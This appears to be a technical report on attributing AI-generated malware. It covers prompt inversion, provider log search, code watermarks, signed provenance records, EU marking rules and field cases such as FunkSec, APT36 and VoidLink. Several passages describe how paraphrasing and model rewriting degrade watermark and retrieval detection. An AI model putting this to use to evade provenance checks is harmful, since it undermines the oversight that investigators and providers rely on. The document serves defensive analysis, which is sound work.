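Different prompts can produce the same output, so the output may not determine the prompt even in principle. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield 2. Suhail and colleagues sampled seven prompts for one answer about competitors' prices. One was the true prompt and the others asked related questions in different words, so an analyst without the original could not have known which was right.

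Bayes' rule describes what an ideal guesser would do:

P(prompt, given the code) ∝ P(code, given the prompt) × P(prompt)

Suppose two prompts are equally likely to produce the `sum_even` function from the first section. One asks for the sum of the even numbers in a list, and the other for the total of all entries divisible by two. If people write the first prompt nine times as often as the second, the best guess is always the first, which is right 90% of the time but wrong whenever someone used the second. Inversion therefore favours common wordings, although a rare one would be much better evidence of a common source.

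Running the recovered prompt is a useful but weak check. If it produces similar code, it could have been the source, but so could any other prompt that produces similar code. In tests by Suhail and colleagues, recovered prompts often led to similar answers even when their wording differed from the original.

Inversion also cannot add evidence of common origin beyond what is in the files, because the recovered prompt is computed from them. Two samples may yield the same prompt because both contain the same odd file names and status messages, which the analyst could have compared directly. They may also yield the same prompt because both do the same routine job, in which case the match shows little more than shared function. A recovered prompt is best treated as a hypothesis, and only the provider can check it against what its customers wrote.

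### Searching everything a model has written

A provider that keeps its records does not need to guess. Its difficulty is finding the right request among millions when all it has is a suspect file. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed a search of this kind for prose. They wanted to recognise a model's text after someone had paraphrased it. The provider stores every output, and for each submitted text it finds the most similar one:

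score = highest similarity between the submitted text and any stored output

If the score exceeds a threshold, the provider concludes that its model wrote the text. Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would exceed it.

They then had another model paraphrase long answers to questions, at the heaviest setting they tested. The search still recognised 96% to 98% of the paraphrases when it used BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It recognised 85% to 88% when it compared embeddings. These tests used 3,000 stored outputs from the original model.

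Larger collections make the task harder, because a human-written text is more likely to resemble one of the stored outputs by chance. When the collection grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Short texts are also harder to match. With 2 million stored outputs, the search caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and detection levelled off at about 50 words.

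Repeated rewriting may defeat the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut detection accuracy by 75%. It notes that the later versions may have lost the original meaning, in which case the search should not have matched them.

Krishna and colleagues tested only prose. If an attacker uses generated code unchanged, the search should be easy, because the provider's records contain a copy. Rewritten code is probably harder to find than paraphrased prose, because a paraphrase usually keeps proper names and technical terms, while a rewrite of a program can replace every name its author chose. In the test by Hu and colleagues, even the best detector usually failed to pick the true source of a rewritten project from 20 candidates, and a provider would have to search millions. The search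 can still match on text that has to stay fixed, such as file names, error messages and the functions that connect parts of the program, and some of this text survives compilation.

The score also doesn't show which customer received the code. A search counts as successful if any stored output is similar enough, even one that a different customer received. Nogueira and colleagues found that one model's solutions to the same problem tend to be alike, so a routine file could match outputs that several unconnected customers received. To name an account, the provider would have to show that the file is much more similar to that customer's output than to other customers' outputs for the same task. Krishna and colleagues did not measure this.

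Comparing each file with millions of outputs makes false matches a serious problem. If comparisons were independent, a search of 15 million outputs would need a false-match rate of about one in 1.5 billion per comparison to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. Even then, about ten of every 1,000 files investigators submitted that the model had not written would match some customer's output.

### What accounts and timing add

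A single good match may be enough to uncover a whole family of variants, because the provider can look up what else the same account requested. If the search finds the source of only 20% of an attacker's files and investigators recover ten variants, the chance of finding at least one source is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the misses are independent. They may not be, since an attacker who rewrites one file has probably rewritten the others in the same way.

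From that match, the provider could find the remaining variants without comparing their code. If an account asked for varied versions the way Hortea and colleagues did, its records would contain a long run of near-identical prompts, each with a summary of earlier versions. Those records would be direct evidence of prompt lineage, which an outsider can only infer.

Dates can rule a source out. An output the model wrote on 3 March cannot be the source of a file uploaded to VirusTotal on 1 March. An output from an hour before an attack is a plausible source, but if the model is popular, many other customers will have received code in that hour.

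Identifying an account may not identify the person behind it, because people can share an account or open several. Payment details or network addresses might connect accounts that look separate, but a company that resells access to a model may send thousands of users' requests through a single account. An attacker may also use a stolen access key. For malware like HONESTCUE, which contacts the model from the victim's computer, the network address in the log would normally lead to the victim. Searching the provider's records for the malware's fixed prompt would be more helpful, because it could find every account that sent that exact text.

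Google concluded from the samples and their VirusTotal submissions that one person or a small group made HONESTCUE, so an outside researcher with that data could check the conclusion. If Google claimed that one Gemini account had requested all the code, outsiders could check that only if Google published the requests or let an independent examiner see them.

When a provider links an account to malware, the strength of the claim depends on what the provider discloses. A stored output that matches the sample line by line is strong evidence that the model wrote the matching code. A statement that the account asked for help with similar code is much weaker, because it could be true of many customers. A closest match from a search means little unless the provider also reports the number of outputs searched and the method's false-match rate.

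### Missing records and the cost of keeping them

A provider's records cover only its own service. When an attacker privately runs an open-weight model, one whose developers have published its parameters, there is no central log. Krishna and colleagues name this as a limit of their defence. An attacker may also split requests among several providers. One company might hold the request for a program's encryption code and another the request for its network code, and neither would have a record of the complete program.

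Providers also have to keep records long enough. If a provider deletes requests after 30 days and the malware surfaces two months later, a search will find nothing. Storage is a minor obstacle to keeping them longer. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing all of ChatGPT's output would take about 5 terabytes a month, and a search at that scale took 130 seconds on a laptop. Both figures are probably much too low today, because usage has grown and coding agents produce far more text than chat does.

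The larger drawback is the risk to privacy. Customers send models proprietary code, and a searchable archive of it would be valuable to thieves. Krishna and colleagues warn that even a search tool that returns only "yes" or "no" could leak information, because it searches every customer's outputs. Someone could submit a guess at a company's confidential text and learn whether the model had produced it for anyone.

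Storing embeddings instead of the code would not remove the risk. Suhail and colleagues describe earlier work that reconstructs a text from its embedding, a form of inversion. A provider could keep only cryptographic hashes of its outputs, which reveal much less, but hashes would match only exact copies.

When a provider searches its records for one attacker's code, each false match may lead someone there to read the requests of a customer who did nothing wrong. Lowering the match threshold would find more rewritten variants but also produce more false matches. Limiting the search to accounts already implicated by other evidence would reduce the intrusion and the number of false matches, but would miss accounts that nobody suspects.

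## Watermarks and signed records of origin

A provider can avoid much of this intrusion by marking code as its model writes it. Anyone with the right key can then test a suspect file for the mark without searching customers' requests. A *watermark* is part of the code, while a *signed record* is a separate statement about where the code came from.

### Counting favoured tokens

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known watermark for language models in 2023. Before the model picks each token, their scheme uses a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and an unfavoured list. The model then picks favoured tokens more often than it otherwise would. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the lists in the original scheme change with the preceding tokens, so a token can be favoured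 in one place and unfavoured in another.

A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the favoured tokens. In a text of T tokens without the mark, about γT should be favoured by chance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes that this count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For long texts a normal distribution is a good approximation, so the detector can report how many standard deviations the actual count G lies above the expected one:

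z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose T is 200, γ is 0.5 and the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z is about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score this high. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses a threshold of 4. According to *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), a z-score of 2.33 gives nearly 99% confidence. This means about 1% of unmarked texts score at least 2.33, not that a text with this score is 99% likely to carry the mark.

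If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens with unmarked ones, about 65 of the 100 surviving tokens and 50 of the new ones will be favoured, so G falls to about 115 and z to 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 scores that high, so a scan of 1,000 unmarked files at that threshold would flag about 17. A longer text can compensate. At these rates, an unedited text reaches a z-score of 4 with about 180 tokens, and a half-replaced text with about 710.

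Real losses can be larger, because replacing one token also changes the favoured list for the next token. If each list depends on one preceding token and the edits fall at random, only a quarter of the positions keep both the original token and the original preceding token. The expected count is then about 107.5 and z is only 1.1. Similarly, changing all nine names in the `sum_even` function from the first section affects 17 of its 26 tokens, because most names are followed by a token that isn't a name.

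### Why code has less room for a mark

A watermark needs places where several tokens would work equally well. *Entropy* measures this freedom, and is high where the model spreads probability over many tokens and near zero where only one fits. Code has low entropy because its grammar is strict and programs have to run. A model that has named a variable `total` must repeat that name wherever it uses the variable, so three appearances involve only one free choice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *RoCoMark* that changing even one token can stop a program from compiling or alter what it does.

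*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduced SWEET, which marks and counts only high-entropy tokens. Leaving out the other tokens can make the watermark easier to detect. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, the model had a free choice for 40 of them, and 32 of those 40 are tokens the watermark favours. About 80 of the other 160 are also favoured, by chance. Counting all 200 tokens gives G = 112 and a z-score of 1.7, while counting only the 40 free choices gives (32 − 20)/√10, or 3.8.

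The detector has only the finished file, so it must estimate where the model had several plausible tokens to choose from. SWEET uses a fixed entropy threshold, which Zhang and colleagues expect to work poorly across code of varying complexity. SWEET also lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, most clearly on the harder problems. A later method, EAW, instead adjusts the strength of the watermark to the local entropy.

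*TTMark* (2026) describes a way to get more signal from the same text by marking tokens in pairs. At low entropy, the expected z-score of each choice is roughly proportional to its entropy. A pair has about twice the entropy of a single token, and a text has half as many pairs as tokens. The combined z-score for the whole text is therefore about 41% higher (a factor of √2). Pairing does not help where the code leaves no choice of tokens.

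Much of the freedom in how a program is written is in its comments. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting the comments significantly weakens both SWEET and another leading watermarking method, EWD. Compilers also discard comments, so a watermark that is mainly in the comments would probably not survive compilation.

### Marks in the structure of a program

A *structural watermark* encodes a message in the choice between equivalent ways of writing code. For example, a provider can let `total += n` stand for 0 and `total = total + n` stand for 1. *MATRIX* (2026) describes the general form, in which a marking tool turns a message, such as the identity of the code's creator, into bits. Each bit determines whether or how the tool applies a behaviour-preserving transformation, and a detector reads the bits back from the form of the code.

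RoCoMark, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, can mark a program after the model has finished writing it, so it doesn't interfere with the writing. One neural network encodes a message by choosing a structural change and new variable names for each program, and a second network recovers the message. In the team's test, more than 99.7% of programs that worked before marking also worked afterwards.

Other tools try to make the message survive edits. MATRIX adds redundant bits, as error-correcting codes do, so the detector can repair a few wrong ones. *CLASP* (2025) describes a detector that compares a suspect file with the most likely original and reads the bits from the differences. *SynMark* (2026) describes a token watermarking system that learns from programs that do the same job. It ties the mark to the meaning of the preceding code instead of its exact words, so renaming affects the mark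 less.

A watermark's message could identify a customer as well as a model. Four bits distinguish 16 sources, and 20 bits are enough for about a million customer accounts. But short programs offer few structural choices for encoding bits, and longer messages are more likely to contain errors. With eight-bit messages, RoCoMark recovered 91.2% of the individual bits, compared with 82.0% for RoSeMary and 78.4% for SrcMarker, two earlier tools. If the errors are independent, RoCoMark would recover an entire eight-bit message only about 48% of the time (0.912⁸). Watermarks therefore can't reliably identify individual customers from short pieces of code.

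### Tests under renaming and rewriting

Renaming identifiers mostly damages watermarks that depend on tokens. *SWaRL* (2026) reports a test on short Python programs with 10%, 30% or 50% of their identifiers renamed. The original favoured-list method and SWEET became clearly less accurate as the share rose, while SWaRL, which trains the model to leave a detectable pattern, kept a high AUC throughout.

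Zhang and colleagues tested RoCoMark against renaming and rewriting. They had five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite watermarked programs under four sets of instructions and kept only rewrites that passed functional tests.

| Change to the marked code | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Half of the variables renamed | about 0.90 |
| Rewritten by a language model, average over five models | 0.74 |
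| Rewritten under the broadest instructions, RoCoMark not yet trained on rewrites | 0.61 |

RoCoMark trains on rewritten code in rounds. A language model searches for rewriting instructions that defeat the detector, the detector trains on the results, and the search starts again. On rewrites by one of the five models, this raised the detector's AUC from 0.706 to 0.741 in the best round. A further round did not improve it, perhaps because the detector had begun to overfit to the rewrites it had seen. On the same rewrites, RoSeMary scored 0.718 and SrcMarker 0.695, so RoCoMark's lead is small.

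An AUC of 0.74 gives an analyst only weak evidence. RoCoMark reports a mark only if all four bits of the message match. This happened for 46.4% of marked programs after that one model rewrote them, and for 4.6% of the original unmarked programs, which were not rewritten. The likelihood ratio of a detection is therefore about 10, and a scan of 1,000 unmarked files would produce about 46 false alarms. Part of the problem is that the message is short, since random bits match a four-bit message once in 16 attempts. The test also doesn't show how often RoCoMark would wrongly find its mark in unmarked code that a model had rewritten.

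The rewrites had to keep each function's name, inputs and return type. Hu and colleagues allowed their coding agents to restructure entire projects, which would probably do more damage to a watermark. The programs were also short, whereas a large project would have room for many copies of the message.

CLASP's developers report that their mark stayed readable after GPT-4o rewrote the code. This may not hold for current models, because GPT-4o is old and Zhang and colleagues found that the damage depends on which model does the rewriting.

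### Watermarks already in use

Anthropic now watermarks the output of its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). A model normally uses a random number to choose between equally suitable words. SynthID-Text derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, without pushing the model towards a favoured list of words. Someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. Anthropic applies no mark where only one answer is correct, as after "2 + 2 =". It expects code to carry less of the mark than most other text but says the mark can appear in comments, for example.

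According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the 200 data-theft programs for Hortea and colleagues, though some settings make the mark unreliable on that model. If the researchers repeated their experiment today, an investigator with access to the detector might find the mark in some of the files.

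Finding the same watermark in two code variants would show only that they share a generator. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Even a perfect detector, like a classifier that names the model, therefore could not link the variants to any of these. The watermark's false-alarm rate, unlike a classifier's, does not depend on the code in a test set.

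As with a classifier, the result is clearer when files that other evidence has already linked are tested together. Ten variants of equal length that each have a z-score of 1.4 are inconclusive individually, but their combined z-score is 1.4 × √10, or about 4.4. This works only if the files are independent, so a passage that all ten share, such as the status messages in the programs by Hortea and colleagues, should count only once.

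Anthropic offers the detector only in a private preview, to groups such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own output. Each provider has its own key, so an investigator with an unknown sample would have to ask every provider. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one reply corrects an earlier denial and confirms that text from the Gemini API carries the mark. If that is right, code that malware like HONESTCUE fetches from Gemini would also carry it, but a short program may contain too few free choices for a detector to find the mark.

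A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Anthropic lists other explanations, including short passages, heavy editing, and models that did not yet support marking. A privately run open model may not add a mark, since whoever runs it controls how it picks tokens.

### Signed records of who built or wrote the code

Software companies can also document a program's origin with a *build attestation*, a signed statement of how the program was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for these attestations. The build service records which source code it used, which steps it ran and the cryptographic hash of the finished file, then signs the record. At SLSA's higher levels, a separate hosted service produces the record, so the developer can't easily forge it.

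Sigstore makes signing easier by letting developers prove their identity with an existing login, such as an email account. It issues a certificate that expires within minutes and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Anyone who downloads the program can calculate its hash, compare it with the signed hash and see which identity signed it.

An attestation identifies a file by its exact hash, so an attestation for one variant doesn't cover any other. It also describes how the program was built, but not whether a person or a model wrote the source code. But the signer's identity can link files that have nothing else in common. If the same Sigstore identity signed two malicious packages, that is strong evidence of one operator, unless somebody stole the account.

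Notes stored with the source code come closer to identifying its author. Git, the version-control system that most developers use, stores a message with each saved change, or *commit*. Coding tools such as Claude Code can add a line to that message that lists the AI model as co-author. The line is ordinary text, so anyone can add or delete it. If the developer signs the commit, the signature shows who vouched for the line, but the line can still be wrong.

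A commit note covers the whole change, even if the model wrote only three of its 200 lines. Agent Trace, an open format proposed in early 2026 by the makers of the coding tool Cursor, records authorship by line range. Each record identifies the contributor as a person, a model or both, and can link to the conversation that produced the code. With that link, an investigator could establish prompt lineage directly, which no other method in this section allows. However, this depends on the tool writing the record and the developer keeping it.

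When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches a Content Credential, which is signed metadata in an open format called C2PA. Converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove the credential. Plain source code has no standard place for such metadata, which would have to go in a separate file.

All these records certify only code whose makers cooperate. They help a company prove where its own software came from and detect fake updates that lack its signature. Attackers have no reason to keep honest records, and many harmless programs have none either. If 99% of malware and 90% of harmless programs lacked a build attestation, a missing attestation would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is almost no evidence that a program is malicious, and it would give no evidence about which programs share a source.

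### The EU's marking rules leave out source code

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make this content detectable as AI output. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

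The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, exclude source code from the duty. They define source code as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The exclusion may extend to comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, and code is not written for people to interpret or act on. Output that passes only between machines is also exempt, which would seem to cover malware that requests code from a model and runs it without showing it to anyone.

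The exclusion probably has limits. The law firm William Fry reads it as covering comments inside the code but not separate documentation or explanations that the same system writes. On that reading, a provider would have to mark an AI-written ransom note in a separate text file, but not the program that displays the note. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

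The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code published on 10 June 2026, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It calls for signatories to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, the length in the worked example above. According to the code, the mark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text, and providers may restrict its detector to verified experts. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the code is adequate. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories.

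Providers can choose to mark code, and Anthropic's watermark applies to all text from supported models worldwide. But a provider that excluded code would still meet the marking duty as the Commission interprets it, so investigators can't assume that code from other companies' models carries a mark. Under the code of practice, logging is an optional supplement limited to outputs, and there is no general commitment to keep the prompts that could show which customer asked for a program.

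## AI-written malware found in real use

Investigators who examine malware from real attacks usually work from the files, the computers that ran them, and whatever the attackers forgot to remove. They rarely have a watermark detector or a provider's records. In the cases published so far, traces the attackers left behind linked samples to each other more often than similar code did.

AI-written malware has rarely been found in real use. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* finds that most AI use in attacks during the first half of 2026 added to existing methods instead of replacing them. Of the 12 samples that Unit 42 found on protected computers, eight were builds of one ransomware program, FunkSec. The other four were from different families, and at least two of them counted as AI malware because of their branding or the lures around them, not because a model had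 written their code. Unit 42's endpoint records stop in June 2025, 14 months before it published the analysis, so they don't cover the spread of newer samples.

### Names left behind by the build

The FunkSec group appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims in December alone. Unit 42 dates the FunkSec builds to 1–6 January 2025 and links them by their shared Rust code and project names. Microsoft's build tools put debugging information in a separate .pdb file and store that file's path in the finished program. The paths in the FunkSec builds include the names Dev, Funksec, Darkzone and Darkfunk. Unit 42's text refers to seven builds, but its list of files has eight, and the total of 12 is correct only if there are eight.

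Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) covers the same eight files and a ninth. Its analysts found traces of one Windows user's home folder, where the developer had compiled the ransomware, and that most versions had been uploaded to VirusTotal from Algeria. They also found two nearly identical ransom notes, one naming FunkSec and the other a group called Ghost Algeria.

Many developers might name a project Dev, but few would choose Darkfunk. Together with the shared code, these details are good evidence that one person or team built the files. They are not evidence of a shared generator or prompt. They also don't show that one attacker used all the builds, because FunkSec had begun to offer its ransomware to other criminals as a service.

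Separate evidence suggests that a model helped write the malware. Check Point Research cites the group's own statements about using AI, and code comments in perfect English from people whose forum posts were in very basic English. It also found odd repetition in the program, such as a folder-encryption routine that the code calls in five places. Unit 42 considers seven builds in six days a sign of AI-assisted development. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can produce seven builds in an afternoon by changing a few lines and recompiling. The code shared by the builds is also more consistent with successive edits of one program than with seven separate answers to a prompt.

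Arctic Wolf describes a similar family called NyxStealer, which steals browser passwords. Its analysts followed the malware through six generations that share a codebase and an unusually named working folder, nyx-local. The two versions in their list of indicators use different Telegram bot tokens, which are passwords that let a program send messages through a particular account. A shared token would have been strong evidence of a single operator, but different tokens are little evidence against one because anyone can create a new bot. The developers also sell NyxStealer to several customers, so versions with different operators can still come from the same source.

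### Marks of the chatbot

Other leftovers come from the model. Of a subset of samples that Arctic Wolf reviewed by hand, more than half had file names starting with `deepseek_`, apparently because attackers saved the chatbot's answer under that name and never changed it. Some scripts also contained bracketed citation numbers in the code, which DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. These suggest that someone asked it to research a technique and pasted the answer into the malware.

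Both marks are evidence only of a shared generator. The figure of more than half is also weak evidence about malware in general, because Arctic Wolf picked 92 scripts for manual analysis partly for their distinctive attribution markers, and a file name containing a chatbot's name is such a marker.

Arctic Wolf also sorted samples by the human language in their comments, variable names and messages. It identified Russian, Portuguese, Turkish and Indonesian groups with high confidence, and English and Chinese groups with medium confidence. Unlike the model's own habits, language gives some information about the person who wrote the prompt. But if one attacker in 20 worked in Turkish, Turkish comments in two samples would give a likelihood ratio of at most 20 for a common source, too low to pick out related pairs in a large collection.

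Shared mistakes can be just as misleading. Among the samples that could not run, one of the most common faults was an attempt to load Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, as a Python library. Mimikatz is a Windows program and no such library exists, so the script stops at once. A model could make this mistake for two unrelated people, much as the models in the test by Nogueira and colleagues failed on the same inputs, so an analyst who found it in two files could wrongly infer that one was copied from the other.

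### One design in two languages

Malware rewritten in a new programming language loses nearly all textual similarity to its earlier versions. Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender studied such a case in March 2026. In *APT36*, they describe tools written in Nim, Zig, Crystal, Rust, Go and other languages, which they attribute with medium confidence to APT36, a Pakistan-based group that spies mainly on the Indian government. They call the tools "vibeware" because the group appears to produce them quickly with AI and pays little attention to quality.

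Two of the tools, CrystalShell and ZigShell, are *backdoors*, programs that let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. CrystalShell is written in Crystal and receives commands mostly through the chat service Discord, while ZigShell is written in Zig and mostly uses Slack. Despite these differences, their check-in messages to the operator have the same format, they encode messages in the same way, and their command syntax differs only in a short prefix. Schipor and colleagues conclude that ZigShell is a direct port of CrystalShell.

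Among the field reports, this is the best evidence that code variants can stay linked after a complete rewrite. Two backdoors written by unrelated people would share a function, but probably not the wording of their announcements. The operators also had a reason to keep the protocol stable, since changing it would have meant changing the small graphical program they used to encode commands and decode replies. The runs of code that survived in every version by Hortea and colleagues also came from places where one part of a system has to fit another.

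The protocol does not show whether a model translated the code or someone wrote both versions from one plan. A shared bug would help settle this. For example, CrystalShell's status check resets the time of last contact before reading it, so an infected computer always appears to be online. The researchers do not report whether ZigShell has the same bug.

Two other tools, LuminousStealer and LuminousCookies, contain a build path with the user name "kumar". Schipor and colleagues suspect that the group chose this common Hindu name to mislead investigators. A false name can still link two files to the same computer. But a match on "kumar" is weaker evidence than a match on a rare name would be, and anyone who reads the published analysis can now copy the name.

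The attribution to APT36 depends mostly on older tools. Many other groups also have two of the tools the attackers used, the open-source Havoc and the commercial Cobalt Strike. A custom loader called Warcode is better evidence because investigators had seen it in earlier campaigns. Several of the password-stealing components descend from one public GitHub project, so a code comparison would match them to each other and to the tools of any unrelated criminal who had copied that project.

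### Links from the break-in itself

Some samples have no related samples to compare them with, so investigators can attribute them only through the attack in which they were found. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a PowerShell script that IBM's analysts found on an infected server in early 2026 and named Slopoly. They attributed it to a criminal group they track as Hive0163 because the group's known backdoor had installed the script during an attack that also involved the group's Interlock ransomware. This evidence does not depend on the script resembling other code.

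This supports a common operator but not a shared generator, because IBM could not determine which model wrote the script. Its analysts think a weaker model wrote it, judging by the code's quality. Slopoly's comments call it "polymorphic", although it cannot change its own code. IBM believes a separate builder program fills in details such as the server address and a session number for each copy, and may also change function names. If so, other copies would differ in those details and share the rest. Older tools handle that kind of variation fairly well.

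A shared server can link files in the same way. Rapid7, another security company, followed an alert from a customer's computer to a server whose contents anyone could list. The server held shortcut files that the attacker had generated in bulk, fake web pages, scripts and several kinds of malware, and the operator had used generative AI throughout. A collection like this links programs that do different jobs and that no similarity measure would group.

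The incident described in Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* offered much less evidence. On 3 June 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials ran a PowerShell script that listed the users, computers and groups in a company's network. Huntress, which sells security monitoring, rebuilt the script from the Windows event log. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had repeatedly pasted errors back into a chatbot. The script tried five ways to find the network's main server, the last of which used an example server name that nobody had replaced. It also summarised the results in a formatted web page, which an attacker would have little use for.

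Huntress considers the script "undeniably" AI-generated. The title, the five fallbacks and the web page together make a strong case, but the example name alone would not. Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, a company that fights advertising fraud, told Zorz (2026, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*) that she has long seen placeholder names in malware whose authors had copied examples from the internet by hand.

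Nobody has published a second copy of the script, so none of the three links applies to it. The attacker also logged in remotely, mapped the network, and brought in a legitimate file-transfer program that thieves often use to copy data out. Huntress says it has seen this standard routine for years, so the routine does not distinguish this attacker from many others.

### A case with the instructions attached

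None of these cases shows that two samples came from the same prompt. The closest thing to direct evidence of prompt lineage comes from VoidLink, a large malware framework for Linux. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that the developer mistakenly left open a server containing the source code and files that the programming assistant TRAE had saved automatically. These files included a summary of the developer's first instructions, written in Chinese, and detailed plans and coding rules that a model had produced.

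The plans, the earliest dated 27 November 2025, describe three teams and 20 to 30 weeks of work. By 4 December the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code, so the researchers concluded that one person had probably directed a model to do nearly all the work. Based on the malware alone, they had first thought it came from a larger, well-funded effort.

Check Point Research then compared the coding rules with the source code and found that the conventions and structure matched closely. They also gave the plans to a model in the same programming tool and had it carry out the work stage by stage. The result increasingly resembled the real VoidLink in structure and content. They attribute this to the detailed plans, which leave little up to the model, although the choice of model still affects the style.

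This supports the idea that a long and specific prompt leaves a recognisable imprint on the code. But the researchers judged the resemblance by eye and gave no similarity score. They also had no control, such as a framework the same model had written from someone else's plans, so some of the resemblance may come from the model or the type of program. An investigator with only a compiled copy of VoidLink would not have had the plans needed to repeat the test.

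### Does rewriting defeat grouping?

Several vendors claim that AI lets attackers keep their malware from being grouped by similarity. Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, makes the most direct claim in its post *Promptmorphism* (2026). The term means using a language model to repeatedly rewrite a *loader*, the small program that runs first and brings in the main malware. Gen Digital says this can reduce byte-level similarity and "break simple clustering".

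Gen Digital's post offers one real example, a loader that criminals rent out. Within days, its developers changed where the loader stored its encrypted payload, how they encoded it and, at least once, which cipher they used. The post gives no sample count, similarity scores or clustering results, so the example can't show that clustering failed. The analysts evidently recognised each version as the same loader, so some way of grouping them worked.

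The example may not involve a language model either. Most of the changes in the post's list repackage the same program, as polymorphic malware did long before language models. Gen Digital acknowledges that templates, automated build systems or programmers working by hand can also produce rapid changes. Its general claim is still plausible, because the detectors in the test by Hu and colleagues no longer recognized most rewritten projects.

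Matching two samples of the loader also doesn't establish that the same attacker used both. Gen Digital saw it deliver at least two kinds of malware, Wincir and Stealc, so two victims with the same loader may have been attacked by unrelated people who got it from the same supplier.

Schipor and colleagues claim that unusual languages "reset the detection baseline" because security products are better adapted to common ones. They do not report detection rates for the same tool in a common and an unusual language. Their conclusion also weakens the claim, since they argue that the strategy is aimed at signature scanning, which modern products no longer depend on. They could still group the tools, but unlike most defenders, they could read the operators' messages on Slack and Discord and examine the group's infrastructure, where the user name "Nightmare" kept recurring. Their analysis would omit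 any tool they failed to connect to the group, so the success rate of their grouping is unknown.

IBM, by contrast, expects unrelated attackers to end up with similar control programs, which will make it harder to attribute any of them to one developer. This is a risk of false links, whereas Gen Digital worries about missed ones. Both could be right, because a model can vary the code it writes for one customer and still produce similar code each time for another. IBM bases its forecast on a single script, however, and gives no data on how alike such programs are. IT Brew (2026) quotes an IBM analyst who calls the mediocre quality of such scripts "likely temporary".

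### Hundreds of packages, little new code

If attackers were already rewriting malware on a large scale, public package registries would be a good place to see it. Attackers upload many malicious packages to npm, a registry where developers download ready-made JavaScript code. These campaigns involve hundreds of files at a time, but investigators group them easily because the attackers mostly copy their code.

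The largest recent example dates from August 2026. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789 slightly different packages, published from many disposable accounts, that all deliver the same loader. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 components and identifies recurring name parts, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", and version numbers starting with 35. OpenSourceMalware, which also found only minor differences between the packages it analysed, traced the downloads to three web hosts, with a Russian domain as a fallback. Because the names, the loader and the hosts separately link the packages to the same campaign, the grouping is much more reliable than it would be with only one of these clues.

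The role of AI in this campaign is uncertain. OpenSourceMalware's Paul McCarty told The Hacker News (2026) that the names look either AI-made or randomly generated. Even if a model generated the names, the attackers may not have used it to write or change the code.

Two smaller campaigns show the same pattern. Microsoft (2026) grouped 33 packages that imitate companies' internal software because they all contain the same disguised installation script and contact the same server. The attackers behind PhantomRaven also used names that look AI-generated. Their packages download the malicious code from elsewhere. VPN Central's *New PhantomRaven npm wave uses 88 malicious packages to steal developer secrets* cites the security company Endor Labs' finding that 257 of that code's 259 lines stayed the same from wave to wave. Almost any tool in the earlier sections could link files that are 99% identical.

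Packages can also be linked by what they import. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in a campaign ReversingLabs analysed, the first layer of packages contains no malicious code but imports a second layer that contains it. When npm removes a second-layer package, the attackers quickly replace it. If a first-layer package that imported the old one later imports the replacement, that would link the two, however different their code.

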